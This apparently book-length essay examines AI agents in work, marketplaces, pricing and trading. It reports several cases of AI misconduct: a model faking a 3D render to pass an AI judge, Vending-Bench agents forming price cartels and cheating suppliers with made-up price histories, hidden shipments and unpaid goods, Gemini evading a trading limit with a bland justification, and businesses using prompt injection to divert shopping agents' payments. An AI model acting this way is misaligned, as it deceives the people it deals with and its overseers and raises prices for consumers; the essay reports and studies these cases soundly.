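In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newest models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Epoch AI has partly automated one task, making charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped chart-making from the test. They expect other tasks to be automated one at a time, as models reach the full standard for each.

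### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. Its designers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, a professional's finished work, and a record of the time and money it took. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, but a few large ones raise the averages to $632.60 and 28.9 hours.

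An agent receives the brief and the files and hands in its own version. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. The rate climbed quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The highest scores Scale Labs lists are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1.

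Some of this improvement comes from better working conditions. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and budgets of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They had a critic, a second agent that checked the work against the brief and sent it back for changes. The higher scores therefore don't show how much the models alone have improved, but they are still the relevant ones for business because a firm could organize its agents in the same way.

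A design agency couldn't dismiss a fifth of its staff on the basis of a 21% score, because it would first have to know which fifth of the agents' work was good enough to send out. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every good project, nearly two-thirds of those it accepted would have been unacceptable to a client. In one case GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture from the model. It built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

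An agency that relied on AI judges like this one would soon lose its clients, so it would have to pay people to inspect everything. Inspection can cost much less than doing the work, so agents that finish one project in five might still save money. But for now the inspectors would decide which work the firm sells.

The index also leaves out much of what an office company does. It excludes projects that involve talking to clients and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Somebody has also found the client, agreed a price and written the brief before the agent starts. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

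### A company with eight employees

Founders have had more success when they use AI to make the product and run the rest of the business themselves. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44 as a side project in early 2025. Its customers describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an AI system builds it. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that the company had gained 250,000 users in six months and made $189,000 in profit in May, after paying for the language models. The website builder Wix then bought it for $80 million. Shlomo had no outside investors and was the only owner, but Base44 had eight employees by the time of the sale.

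Shlomo decided what to build and did much of the selling, largely by posting about the company's progress on social media. Shlomo also brought in larger companies as partners and agreed to sell the company to Wix. The Remote Labor Index leaves out most of these tasks. They depend on other people's trust, and it can take months to find out whether the founder did them well.

One person owned Base44, managed it and was entitled to the profit. This is how a much older kind of business works, such as the one Ines ran when she sold tea from her kitchen. AI let the owner serve far more customers with a small staff, but it didn't take over any of the owner's roles.

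### Patel's fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will eventually change companies much more than this. In a January 2025 essay, quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he discusses companies in which AIs as capable as humans do all the work, including the management. He complains that most people picture human-level AI as a very smart assistant who can work around the clock, and overlook that AIs are digital, so "they can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". Patel later narrated an animated version of the essay, *What will automated firms look like?* (2025).

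Patel's argument starts with the ability to copy AI workers. A firm that wants another excellent engineer today has to find one, outbid other employers and wait for the new person to learn how the firm works. Once a firm has an excellent AI engineer, it can make a thousand more for the price of the computing, each with the original's skills and unwritten knowledge. It can also copy a good AI manager to run every department with the same judgement.

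Patel expects AI firms to merge what many copies learn into one model. If one copy learned from a customer in Osaka that an instruction was confusing, all of them would know. When an experienced human employee resigns, the company loses most of what that person knew, because people can pass on knowledge only by talking, writing and demonstrating.

Finally, one AI could oversee the entire firm. Patel's example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who cannot follow the work of some 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could send copies of itself into every team, read every report and customer complaint, and combine what it learned into a single strategy. Only the amount of computing power the company gave it would limit how much it could follow.

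A few human executives have already tried a modest version. At ClickUp, a software company with 1,300 employees, staff who want a decision from the chief executive, Zeb Evans, must first work through the problem with an AI agent trained to stand in for him (Lazzaro, 2026). This saves Evans time, and staff can still go to him when the agent isn't good enough.

### Why such a firm might win

Coase's theory suggests why a company like this could beat its human competitors. He thought firms stop growing partly because managers make more mistakes as they have more to organize.

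Suppose a publisher needs translations, and finding and negotiating with an outside translator costs $50 per job. A manager with 100 jobs a week can organize each one in-house for $20. With 1,000 jobs a week, the overwhelmed manager makes more mistakes and the cost reaches $60 per job, so the publisher starts buying translations from outside before it gets to that volume. If the publisher could add a copy of the manager for every 100 jobs, and the copies could coordinate almost for free, the cost would stay near $20 and the publisher would keep growing.

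Cheaper market transactions would favor smaller companies, but Patel expects the savings inside the firm to be larger, because identical copies of an AI can exchange information faster and more completely than separate companies. Copies also have no careers to protect, so they have less reason to hide bad news from the boss. Patel still doubts that one company would take over the whole economy, because any plan needs an outside test, such as profits and losses in a competitive market.

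The argument is weakest on mistakes. Suppose each of 100 human branch managers has a 5% chance of falling for a new kind of invoice fraud. If they judge independently, the fraudster will fool about five of them. If the managers are 100 copies of one agent with the same information, the fraudster will fool either all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but losing money at all 100 branches at once could bankrupt the company. Having a single mind check every decision doesn't help if that same mind made the mistake, as Claudius and its AI chief executive showed on a small scale.

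The agents in today's experiments are also far from pooling their experience as Patel imagines. Luna and the staff of HurumoAI relied on notes, which they could lose or fill with things they had made up. If a firm merged the memories of a thousand such agents without checking them, it would spread the false ones too.

### The case for slower change

Patel's essay is mostly about what happens inside a firm, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, look at everything outside it. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They argue against a general view they call technological determinism, in which superintelligence overcomes every obstacle. The firm Patel describes is a good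 test of their position.

They use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but the trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Reforming the trials can speed them up, but reform is also slow human work. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made the historical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took decades.

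A defender of Patel can answer that a new company with only agents has nothing to rearrange. It doesn't have to persuade 1,300 people to consult an agent, as ClickUp does. If such companies were much cheaper, they could take customers from the old ones without waiting for them to adapt. This is a good answer about the firm's internal organization, but the new company still needs customers who trust it, a bank that will open an account and, in many professions, a licensed human who signs the work, none of which it can copy.

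Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Other benchmarks show a similar gap. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index is 21.25%. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

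It is less clear that the gap is growing. The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than eightfold since its launch, while a software test on which models already score 99% can show almost no further improvement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks and collected more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI mostly improves continuously and across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. That doesn't fit well with a widening gap, though they included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do.

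### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence for Patel would be a company without human managers that won ordinary customers from human competitors and made a profit after paying for its computing. Sales to curious visitors and subsidies from an AI developer would not count. Patel's case would also be stronger if such a company could grow from ten agents to a thousand without making more mistakes per job, or if a lesson one agent learned reliably improved the others' work. HurumoAI's agents needed a limit on how often they could speak before even a handful of them could hold a useful meeting.

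Kapoor and colleagues would appear to be right if agents became able to complete most tasks in the Remote Labor Index but companies still took many years to reorganize around them. Start-ups with only AI staff would provide the most important evidence, because they have no old habits to overcome. If they grew no faster than established companies, the obstacle would probably be customers, regulators and banks.

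The number of hours people spend checking each finished job would be better evidence of whether agents can run a firm like Patel's than layoffs or a billion-dollar company with one employee. If those hours fall towards zero while clients stay satisfied, agents have learned both to produce open-ended work and to judge it, and Patel's firm needs both abilities. Layoffs are weaker evidence because a company can cut staff for many reasons and keep humans in charge of every important decision. Similarly, the one employee of a billion-dollar company might, like Shlomo, still choose the product and win the customers.

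## Marketplaces where AI agents buy, sell and set prices

Companies that use AI agents to buy and sell will increasingly deal with other agents. Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly, and agents can reduce that cost by searching and haggling for a few cents. Suppose Omar would sell an old lamp for as little as $5 and Lena would pay up to $19 for it. The sale would create $14 of value. But if each of them spends half an hour bargaining and values an hour at $20, the bargaining costs $20 in total and the sale isn't worth making. If they each use an agent that costs 10 cents instead, it is.

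In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect new problems, such as congestion when anyone can send thousands of offers, and they treat the net effect as an empirical question.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market they built at Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An agent can search, send messages, propose an order, pay and read replies. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant starts without information about what each business offers, and the service agents start without the customer's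 budget, so the agents have to find out by messaging each other. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

The researchers measured how well each purchase served the customer:

utility = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and V is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order includes every item and extra the customer requested, and 0 otherwise. For example, a customer who wants live music and a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, has a V of $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with both gives a utility of $12, while paying $10 at one without music gives −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases, and it leaves out what the businesses earn.

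The tests covered three smaller open models and commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. One open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much or stopped before paying.

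More choice led to worse outcomes. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve outcomes.

Every model also favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. A platform could probably remove much of this advantage by holding proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, because the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top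 of search results.

Some businesses made false claims in their descriptions, such as a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers or food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the AI. For example, they announced an emergency and told agents not to contact any competitor. Injections often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two of the open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation.

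All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models were generally harder to manipulate, so newer ones may do better. The bias towards first offers is more worrying because Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, was among the worst affected. The simulation also had no repeat business, so restaurants never lost customers for lying.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

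One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another employee told Claude to buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Claude cannot legally own the balls, and Anthropic keeps them in the office "on behalf of Claude".

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. Participants made about two more deals when Opus represented them. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

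The average price was $24.18 when a Haiku buyer faced an Opus seller and $18.63 when both sides used Opus, though these averages may cover different goods. Comparing the same items across runs, Anthropic estimates that sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more and buyers using it paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect.

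The people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Owners normally limit agency costs by replacing a manager who makes bad deals, but they can't do this if the deals look fine to them. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings. A company selling to the public would have much more reason to pay for an agent that outbargains its customers.

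### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Most shops post prices and adjust them to what their rivals charge. Agents that set prices this way could harm customers by competing too little. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

Let πC be a seller's profit per period when both sellers keep prices high, πD the profit from undercutting a rival who stays high, and πN the profit when both compete. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Suppose that after any price cut the two sellers compete for good. Colluding forever is then worth πC ÷ (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth πD now and πN in every later period, or πD + δπN ÷ (1 − δ). Colluding pays at least as well when

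δ ≥ (πD − πC) ÷ (πD − πN)

If a seller earns 10 per period by colluding, 18 in the one period when it undercuts and 4 per period of competition after that, the threshold for δ is 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57. At a δ of 0.5, colluding is worth 20 in total and undercutting 22, so sellers undercut and the high price fails. At 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and undercutting 24, so the high price holds.

Two solvent shops that change prices weekly value a dollar next week almost as much as a dollar today, which puts them far above the 0.57 threshold. Software that changes prices every few minutes exceeds it by even more, because the wait is shorter. Meeting this condition means only that high prices can last. Low prices can last too, and two sellers who never communicate still need some way to reach the high ones.

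Each seller must also notice when the other cuts its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a probability ρ that the rival detects a cut. The threshold becomes (πD − πC) ÷ (πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)). With the same profits and a ρ of 0.5, it rises to 8 ÷ 11, or about 0.73.

### Experiments with pricing agents

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that software can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. The study's two programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. They also learned to answer a price cut with a price war that gradually faded. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and competitors could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that many firms would use such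 programs.

Language models don't need such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit and could see both firms' past prices, but had no other contact with its rival. Prices settled above the competitive level. Combined profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated that profit was the goal. Another version of the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, which led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

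To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Trying to avoid price wars therefore explains some of the behaviour, though the effect is modest. Agents running on GPT-5.2, a much newer model, also set high prices.

Keppo and colleagues tested how well such collusion persists when the sellers differ. Using an open model from DeepSeek, they told some agents to value future profits ("patient") and others to consider only the current round ("short-sighted"), and ran each combination ten times.

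| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

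Most of this fits the theory, though the jump with three sellers is odd. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed it, which is bad news for anyone hoping that a variety of models will keep prices down.

How a firm uses a language model to set prices can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which should push prices down to cost. Agents that read the full price history and set one price each round could still keep prices high. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of prices to draw from at random. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

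Evidence from real markets is more limited and concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing, according to Keppo and colleagues.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, which lets them form an ordinary cartel. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in February 2026 and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model wrote that its "pricing coordination worked."

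Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels with Opus 4.8 than with earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

A contest in the summer of 2026 showed how fragile these cartels can be. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's report. Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin for a chance to win most of its rivals' customers. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows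 Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, but it later proposed price floors.

The $11,182 that Vending Times gives for Opus 5 comes from the version in which each model runs its machine alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from both versions for three newer models, which did not collude. All three made less money when they competed, as sellers should in a working market. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 alone to $10,530 against the others, Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094, and Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930.

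The agents still cheated their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Cartels depend on members keeping their word, so dishonest agents may be poor at fixing prices.

### Why competition law struggles

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a claimant has to show some kind of agreement. The $2.15 price floor would be an easy case if the machines had belonged to three real companies, because the emails would be strong evidence of an agreement and a court would probably treat each agent as its company's tool. Criminal charges against a person would be harder to prove if no human had read the emails.

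Fish and colleagues' agents made no agreement with each other. Each watched its rival's prices and responded, which American law has long allowed human managers to do. The agents' owners may not know this is happening. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it replied that it would not. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning is about what a company should understand, but prosecutors would still need to prove an agreement.

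Recent cases have mostly concerned rivals that use the same pricing software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, accusing it of helping landlords keep rents high by pooling their confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. This approach has some support from the experiment in which the premium fell from 22% to 7% when one agent could not see its rival's prices. But online shops display their prices to everyone, so restricting confidential data would have little effect on them. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software.

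California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its prices. It also makes lawsuits over these practices harder to dismiss early. The bill's definition of a shared pricing algorithm covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. Claude might meet that definition if two rival shops each let it watch the other's prices, but a claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. In 2025, New York went further for housing by restricting landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

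A regulator could instead examine the agents themselves. Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so a law could require firms to include such instructions. Reading the instructions would not be enough, because innocent-looking wording changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, and Bichler and colleagues warn that even checking both the instructions and the model misses the effect of the set-up. A better check would be to run the agent in a simulated market with the instructions and data its owner uses. The regulator could then rerun the same year with different competitors, which is impossible with a human manager.

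### What markets of agents would need

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what institutions such markets would need. Human markets work partly because people can find out whom they are dealing with and hold that person to a promise. An AI agent can be copied, altered or deleted in seconds, so those who trade with it need a reliable link from the agent to a person or company they can take to court. The supplier whose goods GPT-6 Sol kept would need that link to get paid.

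Knowing who owns an agent doesn't help much if the owner can't pay. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools an agent chose, and some of the available options were harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. Shavell's judgment-proof problem is at its worst in these businesses, so requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets would protect their trading partners better than a register of owners alone.

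In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how separate a "sandbox economy", in which agents trade with each other, should be from the human economy. Separation could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy, but they expect the present course to produce a huge, unplanned agent economy closely connected to the human one. They propose credentials that let agents prove who they are, and auctions in which every person's agent starts with the same budget.

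Equal budgets would address only part of the inequality. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and people with Haiku agents still got worse deals. A fair market might also have to offer everyone an agent of similar quality, or limit bargaining by having sellers post one price for all buyers. Posted prices would protect people with weak agents, but would make it easier for sellers' agents to track and match each other's prices.

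### Do cheaper deals make better markets?

Project Deal is good evidence for Shahidi and colleagues' basic argument. Few people would spend an evening haggling over a $12 item, yet the agents arranged dozens of such sales, and 46% of surveyed participants said they would pay for the service. *Magentic Marketplace* also partly supports the argument, because agents that started with good matches could settle the details by conversation and came close to the best result.

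The evidence is weaker on search, which should be one of the largest gains from using agents. An agent can compare a hundred restaurants with little effort, but the agents in that experiment chose worse when they had a hundred to consider. Better models may fix this, but they won't stop easy communication from helping sellers collude. Human sellers have to arrange meetings and keep them secret to run a cartel, while Fable 5 could propose one by email at any time.

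A company that replaces its human buyers with a weak AI agent could lose far more on bad deals than it saves on salaries. The $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved in Project Deal was about 12% of the average price. If a company bought $5 million of supplies a year through a weaker agent and overpaid by the same proportion, it would lose roughly $600,000. The proportion may well be different for business purchases, where buyers know the usual prices. The company's owners might also think the deals were fair, as the employees with Haiku did.

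## AI agents that invest money or hold it

The agents in these marketplaces spent money that somebody had already set aside for shopping. A business also has to decide where to put its capital. An AI agent can choose the investments while the money stays in someone else's account, or it can control the account itself.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the American start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* sets out the rules of this contest, Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders can use them to bet that the price will rise or fall, and can use leverage, which means taking a position much larger than the money behind it.

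Every two or three minutes, each model received the same instructions, recent market data for six cryptocurrencies and the state of its own account. It received no news, and no record of its past decisions except the positions it still held. It then chose whether to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position, and gave an amount, a confidence score and the prices at which it would exit.

One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how leverage magnifies gains and losses. With $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 each, a position of about $67,000. It checked the position 443 times and decided to hold each time. After nearly 16 hours, the price reached Claude's target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The price had risen by less than 3%, but the gain of about $1,840 before fees was 18% of the account. If the price had fallen by 1.5% instead, Claude's exit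 plan would have closed the position at a loss of about $1,030.

Shortly before that sale, a little over two days into its trading, Claude was up 23%. It finished far below its starting sum. The published results differ for the four models that lost money:

| Model | Return, according to Sina | Closing balance, according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
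| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The returns come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and the balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which got them from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. By either count, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of the $60,000.

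A second contest, which Nof1 called Season 1.5, ran for about two weeks from late November 2025. In each of four parallel competitions, the same eight models had $10,000 apiece to trade tokens that track American technology shares. One was a baseline, one required defensive trading, one showed the models their rivals' standings and one allowed high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the competition where it could see its rivals' standings and 12.1% over all four. By late November 2026, Season 2 had not started.

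### Seventeen days of luck

Qwen's victory says very little about its skill. Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. A common test of whether a record of T years could be luck is

t = S × √T

and researchers usually want t to be about 2. A trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, a strong record, would have a t of only 0.2 after 17 days and would need four years to reach 2. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times. A contest with six entrants is also likely to produce a winner who looks good. If each had an even, independent chance of making money, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%.

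The contest is better evidence about costs, because fees are certain, unlike price movements. Gemini made 238 trades in the first season and Qwen made 43. If opening and closing each position cost 0.5% of the account, 43 trades would use up about 19% of the money and 238 trades about 70%, before any gains or losses from the bets. A cost of 0.5% is plausible when leverage makes the position several times larger than the account. In early trials, fees wiped out many small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger trades.

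These habits depend on the set-up. Qwen traded rarely in the first season but made 1,418 trades in the competition that Grok won with 158 trades. Nof1 also found that several models misread the data when the newest prices came first, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how they traded, so whoever writes the instructions makes part of the investment decision.

An owner who supervises an AI trader by reading its explanations may be misled. In one trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's private reasoning contained complaints about the limit. It then reset the count by issuing a new trading plan with a bland justification, and continued to hold.

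### Longer tests and real funds

AI models have done badly in most other trading contests too. The financial blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and ThinkAdvisor reports that the median model made money in only two. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes six weeks of live currency trading by ten models. Qwen came first again, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, lost 15.1%. Models that traded more often did not reliably earn more.

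Researchers have to wait for live results to test how well a model invests. Testing it on old prices would cost less, but its training data may include those prices. If a model was trained on text about the market crash of March 2020, its simulated profits from that month don't show whether it can invest well.

There is little public evidence on real funds. Doug Clinton's firm Intelligent Alpha has a fund driven by language models and also tests how well models forecast company earnings from filings, analysts' estimates and web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Such predictions are useful to an analyst, but they don't guarantee a profit, because the share price may already reflect what other investors expect.

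Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says anyone whose AI trader works will keep quiet about it. Public contests may therefore make AI look worse than it is, but secrecy would also hide failures, so it isn't evidence of hidden successes. Azhang, who has seen more of these trades than most, says language models "can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate software and data around them.

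In all these cases the roles are fairly clear. Nof1 supplied the money for Alpha Arena and took the losses. In an ordinary fund the investors own what the fund earns, and the management firm owes them the same duties whether a person or a model picks the shares.

### Traders that learn to hold back

If many funds used AI traders, the traders could harm a market even while each made money for its owner. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know something about an asset's true value, others trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The informed traders were Q-learning programs, like those in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment.

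Suppose two such programs have information that a $100 share is really worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by 4 cents. If both buy 100 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $400. If both buy 75, the price rises only to $106 and each makes $450. But a program that buys 100 while the other buys 75 makes $500, so each has a reason to buy more. The restraint can last only if the programs give enough weight to future profits, as with sellers who keep their prices high.

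Dou and colleagues found that the programs did learn, without communicating, to trade less aggressively, and for two reasons. When there was little random trading, a program could tell from an unexpected price movement that a rival had probably traded aggressively, and it responded by doing the same. The threat of this response deterred the others from trading aggressively. When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for such threats to work. The programs then traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call artificial stupidity. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program stopped using that strategy before trying it often enough to find out that it was good.

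In both cases the price stays further from the true value, at $106 instead of $108 in the example, so it is a worse guide for everyone else deciding where to invest. The second case is also a problem for regulators, who would find no agreement or threats, only several firms using software with the same flaw. Language models learn differently from Q-learning programs, so it is not yet known whether they would share the flaw.

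### VITAL's seat on the board

Choosing an investment is different from having the authority to make it. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm interested in treatments for age-related diseases, announced it had appointed a program named VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data about biotechnology companies, and the firm said the program would vote on investments like the other board members.

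VITAL had no legal vote, because a company director has to be a legal person and it was not one. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later described it as a board member with observer status. The human members had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the deal, which gave the program something like a veto. But they could have dropped that rule at any time, and anyone suing over a bad investment would have had to sue them or the firm.

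The models in Alpha Arena had no title but much more practical power, because the exchange carried out their orders before any human looked at them.

### How Truth Terminal got rich

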